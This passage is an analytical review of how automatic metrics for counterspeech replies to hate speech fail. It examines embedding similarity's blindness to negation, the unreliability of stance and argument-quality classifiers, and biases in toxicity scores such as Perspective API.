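They measured meaning with human ratings of how well one sentence expresses the other's meaning. They measured syntax by the number of edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, and overlap by single-word BLEU, which ignores order. The morphology score compared word vectors adjusted to bring words with similar grammatical forms closer together. They standardized all the variables, so each coefficient is the number of standard deviations the metric rises when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

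They ran the regression on machine translations paired with references, and on a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. These are the coefficients for meaning and overlap:

| Metric | Translations: meaning | Translations: overlap | Sentence pairs: meaning | Sentence pairs: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Sentence-BERT cosine | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
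| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

On the translations, all nine metrics tested were sensitive to word overlap, with coefficients from 0.22 to 0.64. BERTScore depended more on word overlap than on meaning in both datasets, while Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder, depended more on meaning.

The regression may overstate the role of wording because human ratings are noisy, while the overlap score is exact. Regression tends to shift weight from a noisy factor to a cleaner one that correlates with it. Kaster and colleagues tested directly whether word overlap can outweigh meaning in the metrics' scores, using two altered versions of each of 1,452 sentences. One was a free paraphrase by a professional translator, with an average overlap of 0.49. The other was the original with its nouns shuffled, with an overlap of 0.99. The metrics gave clearly higher scores to the shuffled versions.

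Some of the shuffled sentences are more clumsy than wrong. For example, "Shark injures 13-year-old on dive lobster in California" still reports the right event. In a second test, with 100 sentences from a dataset of tricky paraphrases, the metrics preferred the true paraphrase on average, although BERTScore chose the wrong sentence more often than Sentence-BERT did. But this test was easier because the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original (average overlap 0.84).

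### Negation, antonyms and swapped roles

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh, 2023) reports how far scores fall when a translation contains a planted error. The sentence encoder in the table below is all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used model. The last column gives results for the same encoder after further training on about 62,000 sentence pairs, most of them either negations or paraphrases.

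| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | Sentence cosine | Sentence cosine after negation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| One word replaced by its antonym | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Replaced by an unrelated translation | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

Before the extra training, reversing a sentence's meaning lowered the similarity score only about a seventh as much as replacing the sentence with an unrelated one. The training largely fixed this for negation, but it also lowered the encoder's average score on search tasks from 43.1 to 36.1.

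A small drop is harmless if correct paraphrases still score higher. Li, Michail and colleagues tested this in *Sentence Smith* (2025) with 29 embedding models and about 13,000 sentences. They converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one element and generated a new sentence from the altered graph. They kept only new sentences that a natural language inference model confidently labelled as contradictions. Two annotators checked 200 of the pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98 per cent.

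The altered sentence scored at least as high as a true paraphrase in 31 per cent of cases with antonyms, 29 per cent with negations and 21 per cent with swapped roles, such as "the snake bites the tiger" for "the tiger bites the snake". Models did much worse when the true paraphrase was worded more freely. The best model scored 0.95 out of 1 on paraphrases that closely resembled the original but 0.80 on freer ones, and the encoder from the table above fell from 0.90 to 0.69. Counterspeech is probably harder still, because two good replies can make different arguments.

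The encoder's training data seems to matter more than its age. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (Chiang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) compared 60 encoders on pairs of sentences that differed by about one word. Negation hardly lowered the similarity scores from encoders trained only to match questions with answers, presumably because a negated answer still answers the question. It sharply lowered the scores from most encoders trained on paraphrase data that included contradictions. A third group was trained on 1.17 billion pairs of many kinds, of which only 0.24 per cent came from inference datasets. Most of these encoders rated a sentence as closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym.

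Insensitivity to negation can be useful. A search for fact-checks should find the right article whether a post asserts a claim or denies it. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) reports that encoders trained mainly on inference data got much worse at this search when the claim was negated. General-purpose encoders are built for such tasks too, so we should not expect them to separate support from opposition by default.

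### Newer encoders

Some newer encoders do better. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that larger models are generally more sensitive to negation. But Li and colleagues got their best results from the older sentence-t5-large. The top small model on a general embedding leaderboard in October 2024, cde-small-v1, ranked in the bottom half.

Failures are still easy to find. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that differ only in the words "very well" and reports a similarity of 0.96 with the encoder SONAR. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. One example can't show how often this happens, and even a larger collection can mislead. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two but restate it by changing nearly every word, so a test set of naturally written sentences confounds meaning with wording.

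*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) separates agreement in meaning from similarity in wording. Its test set pairs each of 20 original sentences with statements that agree and statements that disagree with it, some close to the original wording and some far from it. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen disagreeing one, so 0.5 is chance.

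Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. When closely worded reversals were compared with freely worded agreements, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every agreement. With wording held constant, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82 across the 18 combinations. The two strongest encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when complete reversals were compared with paraphrases equally close to the original wording. Good encoders' scores do reflect the reversal, but differences in wording can outweigh it, and wording varies all the time in ordinary text.

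Frias also tested a similarity filter from a working software system. The filter was meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning, but it caught none of 56 such changes. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.96. The study is small, with ten pairs for each combination of wording and agreement in each task, and one annotator labelled all the pairs.

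Cosine similarity appears to do much better in *MOLDCAST* (2026), which uses Wikipedia edits that reverse the verdict on a claim and paraphrases each version by translating it into German and back. Cosine similarity ranked the contradicting version above the paraphrase's true source in only 1.2 per cent of 3,932 test cases. But every paraphrase kept its source's numbers and capitalised words, which the edits usually changed. Shared wording therefore favoured the right answer, unlike in the tests where it favoured the wrong one.

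None of these tests use counterspeech, and the newer ones cover sentence encoders rather than BERTScore. Better encoders don't automatically improve BERTScore, because its package still uses RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, by default for English. A high reported similarity score is therefore no evidence that a reply opposes the message.

### The choice of comparison text

The same formula measures something different when the comparison text changes. In the invented example, ROUGE-1 gives these scores against the hateful message instead of the reference:

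| Reply | Against the reference | Against the hateful message |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the hateful message | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Immigrants do take jobs from local workers | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Immigrants do not take jobs from local workers | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Newcomers often create work for everyone nearby | 0 | 0 |

When a reply is scored by its similarity to the message it answers, a copy of the message scores highest, and a reply that agrees scores higher than one that disagrees. Embedding metrics reduce this bias by giving some credit to related words, but a copy still gets the maximum score. Damo and colleagues compute cosine similarity between the reply and the hateful message. A very low value may mean that the reply is off topic, and a very high one may mean that it parrots the message. The score is therefore more useful for spotting replies at either extreme than for ranking systems.

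Metrics that measure similarity to a reference reward text for matching the habits of the annotator who wrote it, such as their usual length, tone and favourite arguments. A model trained on replies by the same annotators can learn these habits. In the CoARL table, the fine-tuned DialoGPT has a higher ROUGE-L than few-shot GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 scores higher on argument quality. CoARL was also trained on these annotators' replies, so it may rank first on ROUGE-L partly because it learned their style.

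Hengle and colleagues don't state which text they compared replies with when computing BERTScore, and readers can't tell from the score alone. If they used the hateful message, few-shot GPT-4's top score of 0.886 could partly reflect repetition of that message. If they used the references, it reflects closeness to the annotators' answers.

### Where similarity is the right measure

Similarity to a reference works best when there are few acceptable answers. Translation usually has fewer than counterspeech, because the source text fixes what the output should say. In the 2018 WMT data that Zhang and colleagues used, BLEU's system-level correlation with human ratings was above 0.94 in both directions for six of seven language pairs. In a form letter or a standard safety warning, departing from the approved wording may itself be an error, so a low overlap score would be a good reason to look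 at the text.

Scoring against several references makes the metrics fairer on open-ended tasks. BLEU can count matches with any of them, and the BERTScore software uses the closest one, according to the release notes on PyUp. In the example, adding the reference "Newcomers create jobs for local people" would raise the rebuttal's ROUGE-1 from 0 to 0.46. CoARL's dataset has four replies per message, but they don't serve this purpose because each is of a different type.

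Overlap metrics are especially good at detecting copying. Long shared sequences rarely occur by chance, so comparing generated replies with the training data can show whether a model is reproducing it. The same check would be useful for the few-shot systems in the CoARL table, whose prompts contained three human replies to similar messages. High overlap with those replies would suggest that a model had adapted an example instead of writing its own answer. Comparing a system's replies with one another can also show whether it gives nearly the same answer to every hateful message, which scoring each reply separately would miss.

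## Classifiers that judge stance and argument quality

Because similarity scores don't show which side a reply is on, researchers add classifiers that judge stance. Other classifiers rate how well a reply argues. Both kinds learn from human-labelled examples, most of which come from debates on public questions, not from replies to hate speech.

### The pro/con classifier

Pro-Con, one of the Project Debater services, produces the stance scores in the CoARL table, which run from −1 (against) to 1 (for). It is a version of BERT, a 2018 language model often adapted for classification. Bar-Haim and colleagues trained it on 400,000 labelled examples, some from the Lexis-Nexis archive and some from crowdworkers. They created additional examples automatically by replacing the concept under debate with a related or contrasting one.

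In a test on arguments by crowdworkers, Pro-Con picked the right side 92 per cent of the time. The crowdworkers had written one argument for and one against motions such as "We should abolish capital punishment", so the claim at issue was always clear. Hateful messages are often less direct. One example from Hengle and colleagues is "Always quiet before the headscarves show up", which only implies the hateful claim that Muslims disturb the peace. QUARC's reply asks why women in headscarves would disturb the quiet. A person reads this as opposition, but a classifier has to recover the implied claim and recognise the question as rhetorical.

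Topics absent from the training data are a further difficulty. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) describes tests on them as more challenging because the model has to generalise. Each hateful statement in CoARL's test set is in effect a new topic. Neither Bar-Haim and colleagues nor Hengle and colleagues report how often Pro-Con is right about counterspeech, and the 92 per cent figure is weak evidence of that.

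A classifier can also do well on debate data while barely using the topic, if the wording of an argument usually gives its side away. Reversing the message would be an easy way to test for this. A reply that opposes "Immigrants steal our jobs" should support "Immigrants don't steal our jobs", so its score should change sign. If it doesn't, the classifier is scoring the reply alone. Hengle and colleagues don't report such a test.

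### Contradiction as a substitute for stance

Damo and colleagues measure opposition with a natural language inference model instead. The hateful message is the premise and the reply is the hypothesis. The model returns three probabilities that add up to 1: entailment (the reply follows from the message), contradiction (the two can't both be true) and neutral. A good reply should have a high contradiction probability and a low entailment probability.

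Contradiction is narrower than opposition, though. Take the message "Immigrants steal our jobs" and three invented replies:

- "Immigrants do not steal jobs" contradicts the message.
- "Everyone deserves respect" opposes it, but both sentences could be true, so the correct label is neutral.
- "Have you ever met one?" makes no claim, so it can't contradict anything.

Denouncing and questioning replies make up half of CoARL's dataset, and even a perfect inference model would label many of them neutral.

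Some of the scores that Damo and colleagues report are hard to believe. When Llama replied in English to the hateful message alone, the average probabilities were 0.153 for contradiction and 0.225 for entailment, which leaves 0.622 for neutral. For Llamantino, an Italian model, they were 0.070 and 0.604. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that most of Llamantino's replies follow from the hate speech. Llama's entailment score was also higher in Spanish (0.329) and Italian (0.450) than in English, although the messages are translations of the same originals. Llama may write worse replies in Italian, or the inference model may score Italian text differently. By the LLM judges' ratings, quality declined much less, from an average of 3.93 out of 5 in English to 3.61 in Italian.

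Contradiction scores rise when the prompt describes the stereotype behind the message, and the example replies suggest that this is partly due to wording. In one case, Ministral answered a message insulting women who want abortions. Both of its replies reject the insult, but the one written with the stereotype description opens by flatly denying the generalisation, and an inference model can detect such an explicit denial.

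Three human raters per language also judged Ministral's replies to a sample of 25 messages, which allows a rough comparison. These are the English results:

| Information in the prompt | Contradiction probability | Effectiveness, human rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Message only | 0.516 | 3.37 |
| Message and implied claim | 0.236 | 3.09 |
| Message and stereotype description | 0.586 | 4.33 |
| All three | 0.644 | 4.40 |

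The prompts rank in the same order in both columns, but the sizes of the differences don't match. Adding the implied claim cut the contradiction probability by more than half but lowered the raters' score only slightly. Adding the stereotype description raised the probability by just 0.07 but the raters' score by almost a full point. The contradiction probability would therefore be a poor guide to how much better one set of replies is than another.

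### Why GPT-4 seems to agree with hate speech

In the CoARL table, GPT-4's stance scores of 0.149 and 0.148 nominally mean that its replies support the hateful messages. Its toxicity is close to 0.01, but that doesn't rule out such support, because a polite reply can still endorse a prejudice.

Other results from Hengle and colleagues make it unlikely that many of the replies agreed with the hate speech. They asked 35 people with a background in language technology or social science to compare replies. CoARL's replies won only 39 per cent of comparisons with few-shot GPT-4 on contextual relevance and 46 per cent on argumentative effectiveness. Contextual relevance covers how well a reply addresses the message's false claims and stereotypes. A separate classifier labelled 92 per cent of few-shot GPT-4's replies as the requested type, and a quarter of the requests were for denunciations.

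The average stance score is ambiguous. GPT-4's average of 0.149 could mean that Pro-Con scored every reply either −1 or 1 and classed 57 per cent of them as supportive, or that it scored every reply about 0.15 and was nearly undecided each time. CoARL's average of −0.130 is the best in the table, but if its scores were all −1 or 1, more than 40 per cent of its replies were classed as supporting hate speech. All twelve systems average within 0.15 of zero on a scale from −1 to 1, which is odd because nearly all the replies were meant to oppose the message. The table has no stance score for the human replies, so we can't tell what a good reply would score.

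CoARL leads the runner-up, "FLAN-T5 + explanations" with a few-shot prompt (−0.125), by only 0.005. A summary row in the table gives the lead as 0.085, but that is the distance to few-shot GPT-3.5.

One of several possible explanations for GPT-4's score is that it really does support some of the messages. Language models sometimes agree when they are supposed to object. *Argue with Me Tersely* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system that writes one-sentence counter-arguments, found that the older models LLaMA and GPT-3 tended to extend the original argument instead of rebutting it. Unlike GPT-4, however, those models were not trained to follow instructions.

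Pro-Con may be unreliable on hate speech because it was trained on debates. That would affect every system, so it explains GPT-4's position only if GPT-4's replies resemble debate arguments less than the other systems' replies do, which is possible if they are longer or more courteous. The four FLAN-T5 variants have by far the highest toxicity scores in the table and also fairly low stance scores. A classifier that partly scored harsh wording as opposition and courtesy as support would produce this pattern.

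GPT-4 may also restate the claim before rejecting it, as in "The idea that immigrants steal jobs overlooks how many businesses they start." Half of this sentence repeats the hateful message, and a classifier could take the repetition as support. The four GPT rows have the highest cosine similarities in the table, between 0.310 and 0.346, while no other system, including the stripped-down versions of CoARL, exceeds 0.231. These similarities would fit this explanation if Hengle and colleagues compared the replies with the hateful messages, but they don't say which text they used. Few-shot GPT-3.5 fits less well because its similarity is 0.310 but its stance score is below zero.

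Hedged wording could also explain the positive average. A reply might begin "It's understandable to worry about jobs" before disagreeing. The classifier would have to score such concessions as support, since vagueness alone should pull scores towards zero.

The few-shot results fit any explanation based on wording. Adding examples to the prompt changed GPT-3.5's stance score but hardly changed GPT-4's. GPT-4's METEOR and argument-quality scores hardly changed either, so it may have kept its own style. The table may also contain a mistake, as its preprint version did.

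Labelling a sample by hand would show which of these explanations is correct. Annotators would read each message and reply without knowing which system wrote the reply or how Pro-Con scored it. They would record whether the reply opposes the message, supports it, does both or neither, and whether it restates the claim or concedes part of it. The sample should include human replies from the dataset.

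| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 supports some messages | Annotators find supportive replies, and Pro-Con gives these the highest scores |
| Unfamiliar domain | Human replies that clearly oppose the message also score near or above zero |
| Restated claims | Among opposing replies, those that restate the claim score higher, and deleting the restatement lowers the score |
| Hedged wording | Among opposing replies, those with a concession score higher, and deleting the concession lowers the score |
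| Mistake in the table | Scoring the same replies again gives different figures |

More than one of these could be true. Telling them apart might take a few hundred replies, but a much smaller sample would show whether GPT-4's replies really support hate speech. No score can exceed 1, so for the average to be 0.149, at least 14.9 per cent of the replies must have positive scores. If Pro-Con scored those replies correctly, a random sample of 30 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of containing no supportive ones. Until someone checks such a sample, the stance column is weak evidence that CoARL's replies oppose hate speech more firmly than GPT-4's.

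### How ten votes become a quality score

The argument-quality scorer in the CoARL table was trained on the dataset from *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019). For this dataset, 280 contributors wrote 30,497 arguments of 35 to 210 characters on 71 topics. Ten crowdworkers then read each argument and answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, whatever their own opinion. Gretz and colleagues avoided a rating scale because people use scales differently.

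They turned the votes into a score between 0 and 1 with a weighted average:

score = (sum of the yes-voters' reliabilities) / (sum of all voters' reliabilities)

A voter's reliability is the average of their Cohen's kappas with other voters, counting only those who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. Suppose seven people with a reliability of 0.1 vote yes and three people with a reliability of 0.2 vote no. The reliabilities add up to 0.7 for yes and 0.6 for no, so the score is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 0.54, although 70 per cent voted yes.

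The dataset also includes a second score from a statistical model called MACE. MACE treats each argument as having a true yes-or-no answer and estimates the probability of yes, so its scores cluster near 0 and 1. The two methods can score the same votes very differently. In a sample row on the dataset's page, *argument quality ranking 30k*, an argument for abandoning marriage gets 0.85 from the weighted average and 0.30 from MACE. Models trained on the two sets of scores would therefore learn different standards of quality.

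People disagree about which arguments are good. In a study by Gretz and colleagues, voters' average reliability on argument quality was only 0.12. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because the same task also asked which side each argument was on, and average reliability on that question was 0.83. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten quality votes into two groups of five, the two resulting scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.42.

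This limits how well any model can do. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), uses the correlation between the halves to estimate the reliability of all ten votes at 0.59. The square root of that, about 0.77, is the highest correlation even a perfect model could reach. Bar-Haim and colleagues report 0.52 for the Project Debater quality model, roughly two thirds of that maximum.

Small differences in the labels also mean little for individual arguments. Gretz and colleagues asked annotators which of two arguments on the same side of the same topic was better, and discarded pairs on which fewer than 70 per cent of them agreed.

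| Difference between the two weighted-average scores | How often people preferred the higher-scoring argument |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 74% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 90% |
| Over 0.75 | 100% |

Fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs fall in the last row. The systems in the CoARL table average between 0.679 and 0.914, so no two are more than 0.235 apart. For two individual arguments that far apart, even the human labels would rank the better one higher only about two thirds of the time. Averages over 2,960 replies are far more precise, if the model's errors are random and don't favour one system's style.

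### What the quality model rewards

The quality model is a BERT regression model trained on about 27,000 of these arguments. In CoARL's reward formula, the model receives only the reply, so it can't judge relevance. But in describing the results table, Hengle and colleagues write that they treated the hateful message as the topic for both Project Debater services, which suggests that the quality service may have received the message as well.

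Even in that case, the model probably learned little about relevance. The contributors wrote every argument for the topic it is paired with, so the training data can't contain many examples that would teach the model to penalise a good argument attached to the wrong topic.

The labels reward presentation. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) introduced an earlier IBM dataset, also labelled by whether an argument would suit a speech, and predicts that such labels will favour efficient phrasing and penalise obvious mistakes such as typos. In the larger dataset, a badly spelled argument for subsidising student loans scored 0.05. Chat models rarely misspell words, which gives them an advantage over hurried human writers regardless of what either argues.

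Human ratings of CoARL's replies partly support the quality scores. Those scores rank the four systems that people rated, from best to worst, as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, CoARL and DialoGPT. On argumentative effectiveness, CoARL won 38 per cent of comparisons with GPT-3.5, 46 per cent with GPT-4 and 58 per cent with DialoGPT, which implies the same order. The stance scores, by contrast, put GPT-4 last. However, CoARL won only about 31 per cent of its comparisons with either GPT model on grammar and fluency, so fluency may also have influenced the raters' judgements of effectiveness.

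The quality model's training texts are also limited to 210 characters, or about 35 English words, while the human replies in CoARL's dataset average 41 tokens. Many counterspeech replies are therefore longer than anything the model was trained on, and its scores for them are extrapolations.

Two other datasets avoid some of these problems, although neither consists of replies to hate speech. Webis (2020) contains 1,271 arguments with separate scores for rhetorical, logical and dialectical quality and for relevance to the topic. A model trained on it could in principle distinguish an eloquent reply from a logical one, but the dataset covers only 20 topics. *ArgAnalysis35K* criticises earlier collections for vague arguments and a narrow choice of topics, and provides 35,000 arguments from a wider range of sources.

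### Arg-Judge

Lin, Ye and colleagues trained a scorer, Arg-Judge, that does read both texts. Their data comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Annotators with debating experience looked at a quoted statement and the reply to it, and chose the sentence that best countered the statement. Arg-Judge, another BERT model, then learned to assign four kinds of sentence to ranks:

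1. the sentence that the annotators chose,
2. another sentence from the same conversation,
3. a stock reply from a prepared list,
4. a sentence from a different conversation.

People chose only the sentences in the top rank, and a fixed rule supplied those in the other three. Arg-Judge therefore learns to penalise irrelevant and generic replies, which the Project Debater quality model has little chance to learn. But no rank is reserved for sentences that agree with the original statement, so Arg-Judge may be weaker at detecting a reply on the wrong side.

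In a test with one sentence of each kind, Arg-Judge identified the annotators' choice 62 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for ChatGPT and 25 per cent for random guessing. In another test, people had picked the better of two ChatGPT-written replies to each of 500 arguments. Arg-Judge agreed with them in 79 per cent of cases and ChatGPT in 77 per cent. The difference is about ten pairs and could easily be due to chance, but the result is still good for such a small model.

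Arg-Judge's published scores are harder to interpret. The model's raw output ŝ runs from 0 (best) to 4 (worst), and Lin, Ye and colleagues convert it with this formula:

score = max(1/9 − ŝ/36, 1 − 9ŝ/4)

The conversion is meant to spread out the scores of strong systems. Lower raw values are better. Those from 0 to 0.4 map to scores from 1 down to 0.1, and those from 0.4 to 4 map to scores from 0.1 down to 0. The conversion never changes which of two replies ranks higher, but it can change which system has the better average. Suppose system A's two replies have raw values of 0.3 and 0.3, and system B's have 0 and 1. System A has the better raw average, 0.3 against 0.5. After conversion, system B has the better average, 0.54 against 0.33, because its excellent reply now outweighs its mediocre one.

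Arg-Judge's scores also rise with reply length. Across the seven systems that Lin, Ye and colleagues compared, the scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the average number of words per reply. Their own system wrote the longest replies (38 words) and scored highest, and BART wrote the shortest (11 words) and scored lowest. The longer replies may have been better, since the weakest models also wrote the least. But systems with replies of the same length can score differently. GPT-3, GPT-2 and DialoGPT all averaged 15 words and scored 42, 23 and 10. Comparing replies of similar length to the same argument would help separate the effect of length from that of quality.

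Lin, Ye and colleagues' own system had a further advantage because the model behind Arg-Judge also chose the system's reply from several candidates. When they selected candidates at random, the Arg-Judge score fell by 17 points, from 56 to 39. A score from ChatGPT, which had no part in the selection, fell by 7 points, from 50 to 43. The selection step seems to help, but the Arg-Judge score probably overestimates how much.

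### CrowdCounter's two argument scores

*CrowdCounter* reports two argument scores that measure different things. Its argument quality score is a classifier's confidence that the reply is an argument, so a weak argument can score high if it is clearly recognisable as one. The classifier was trained on a collection that *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* describes as having more than 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, each labelled as an argument or not. The counter-argument score is another classifier's estimate of whether the reply is a counter-argument to the message.

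Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, applied the same two measures to replies that Twitter users had written to offensive comments on news articles. Together with figures from *CrowdCounter*, this gives average scores for four sets of human replies:

| Human replies | Argument score | Counter-argument score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers answering Gab posts, older dataset | 0.17 | 0.47 |
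| Crowdworkers answering Reddit posts, older dataset | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Crowdworkers answering Gab posts, *CrowdCounter* | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Twitter users answering comments on news | 0.14 | 0.51 |

All the argument scores are low, although people wrote these replies to counter abusive posts. The Twitter replies have the lowest argument score but the second-highest counter-argument score, probably because of their style. A sarcastic reply can counter a comment without resembling a sentence from a policy debate. Lin, Feng and colleagues classed only 10 per cent of the strategies in the Twitter replies as presenting facts, 17 per cent as humour or sarcasm, and 16 per cent as hostile language.

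The same effect is clearer with questions. *CrowdCounter* compares replies from four models with and without an instruction to write a particular type of counterspeech. When the models had to write questions, their argument scores fell by 22 to 53 per cent. The counter-argument score fell by 11 per cent for two models, stayed the same for the third and rose by 6 per cent for the fourth. A system that asks more questions will therefore get a lower argument score even if its questions are good. For CoARL's dataset, where a quarter of the replies are meant to be questions, the counter-argument score would be fairer.

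Neither score has been compared with human ratings of the replies. Four experts rated replies for *CrowdCounter*, but the paper compares their ratings only with BLEURT and a third classifier, which estimates whether a text is counterspeech. That classifier's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.52 to 0.77, depending on the type of reply. The correlation would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the sample for each type consisted of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring replies, which are easier to tell apart than the replies in between.

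## Classifiers that judge toxicity

A reply can contest a hateful message with a good argument and still be abusive. Stance and quality classifiers don't measure abuse, so tables like CoARL's include a separate toxicity score. Such scores often come from Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, or Detoxify, a set of models from the company Unitary that researchers can download and run themselves.

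### Training and labels

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also scores insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and other attributes, but most researchers use only the general toxicity score.

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw built that year's version of its toxicity classifier. The model first learned general patterns of language by filling gaps in text, half of it from web pages and half from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then trained it on 38 million records that human raters had labelled for toxicity. These records came from texts that clients had sent to the service and were heavily skewed towards English. The model returns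 a number between 0 and 1.

Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. According to Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, the documentation page for one Detoxify model, up to ten people rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say. The wording of these labels follows Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, so agreement between Detoxify and Jigsaw's Perspective is weak evidence that either is right.

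The labels don't quite match the definition, though. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They point out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for raters accept either. A rude reply that wouldn't drive anyone away can therefore count as toxic. They also question whether toxicity drives people away, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

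### What a score of 0.5 means

A toxicity score is meant to be a probability, not a measure of severity. Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, explains that a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" would mean that eight out of ten people would find it toxic. A reply in the same discussion confirms that Detoxify's scores are also probabilities. On this reading, a text that scores 0.5 isn't half as toxic as one that scores 1, and a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious one that few people understand.

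Researchers disagree about whether the numbers can bear even this reading. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, describe Perspective's scores as calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues say they are not, because Jigsaw normalises them on a dataset that is half toxic and half harmless. If a score s is accurate on such a dataset, and a share p of the texts in some other collection is toxic, then:

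chance that the text is toxic = s × p / [s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)]

This assumes that only the proportion of toxic texts differs between the two collections. If 5 per cent of a system's replies are toxic, a reply that scores 0.5 has a 5 per cent chance of being toxic, the same as a reply picked at random, and one that scores 0.8 has a 17 per cent chance.

A middling score may also reflect disagreement among readers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a survey in which participants disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of comments. The score alone doesn't show whether readers would disagree about a text or the classifier is unsure about it.

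### Average score and share above a threshold

Some papers report a system's average toxicity, and others report the share of its texts that score above a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. The two can rank systems differently:

| System | Scores of its ten replies | Average | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine at 0.02, one at 0.92 | 0.11 | 10% |
| B | Ten at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% |

System A has the better average, but only A produced a reply that is probably abusive. B is the better choice for posting replies automatically. If a person will check each reply first, that reply matters less.

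The CoARL table reports only averages, so CoARL's higher figure (0.067, against 0.013 for few-shot GPT-4) doesn't mean that it writes five times as many abusive replies. At most 13.4 per cent of CoARL's replies and 2.6 per cent of GPT-4's can score above 0.5, since a larger share would raise the average, and both shares could be zero. Human-written counterspeech in the three datasets that *CrowdCounter* examines averages between 0.14 and 0.16. The comparison is rough because the classifiers may differ, but these figures suggest that a reply doesn't need a score near zero to be acceptable.

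Studies of language models often generate 25 continuations of each prompt and report the probability of toxicity, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5 for toxicity. This measure emphasises rare failures. If each continuation independently had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above 0.5, the probability of toxicity would be 22 per cent.

### Errors that matter for replies to hate

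Counterspeech usually names the group it defends, and the name alone can raise its toxicity score. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with abuse. Jigsaw disclosed the problem and ran a competition to reduce it, and one of Detoxify's models comes from that competition.

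Dialect has a similar effect. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, tweets in African-American English had an average score of 0.36, compared with 0.26 for tweets in the English typical of white Americans. The shares scoring above 0.5 were 27.9 per cent and 15.4 per cent respectively, so the first group's figure was 1.8 times the second's by this measure and 1.4 times by the average. A higher score doesn't prove bias by itself, because the tweets differed in content as well as dialect. Scores may not be comparable across languages either. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97.

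Toxicity classifiers can also confuse quoting a hateful phrase with using it. A person who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase, while someone who calls it a medieval stereotype only mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this distinction in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using hateful statements and replies by human experts. Judging by the paper's percentages, there were about 90 texts of each kind.

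| Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, insult | 4% | 61% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| RoBERTa hate-speech classifier | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged one reply in five, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points. It also missed more than a third of the hate speech. Many of these statements contain no swear words, such as one that calls feminism a divisive force in society. A generated reply that politely endorses a prejudice could also go unflagged.

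*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) reports that deleting quoted text from real counterspeech and replacing slurs with "person" hardly changed its average toxicity. Most of the toxicity therefore probably came from the repliers' own hostility rather than from quotations or slurs. This suggests that expert-written replies and replies found online may get high scores for different reasons.

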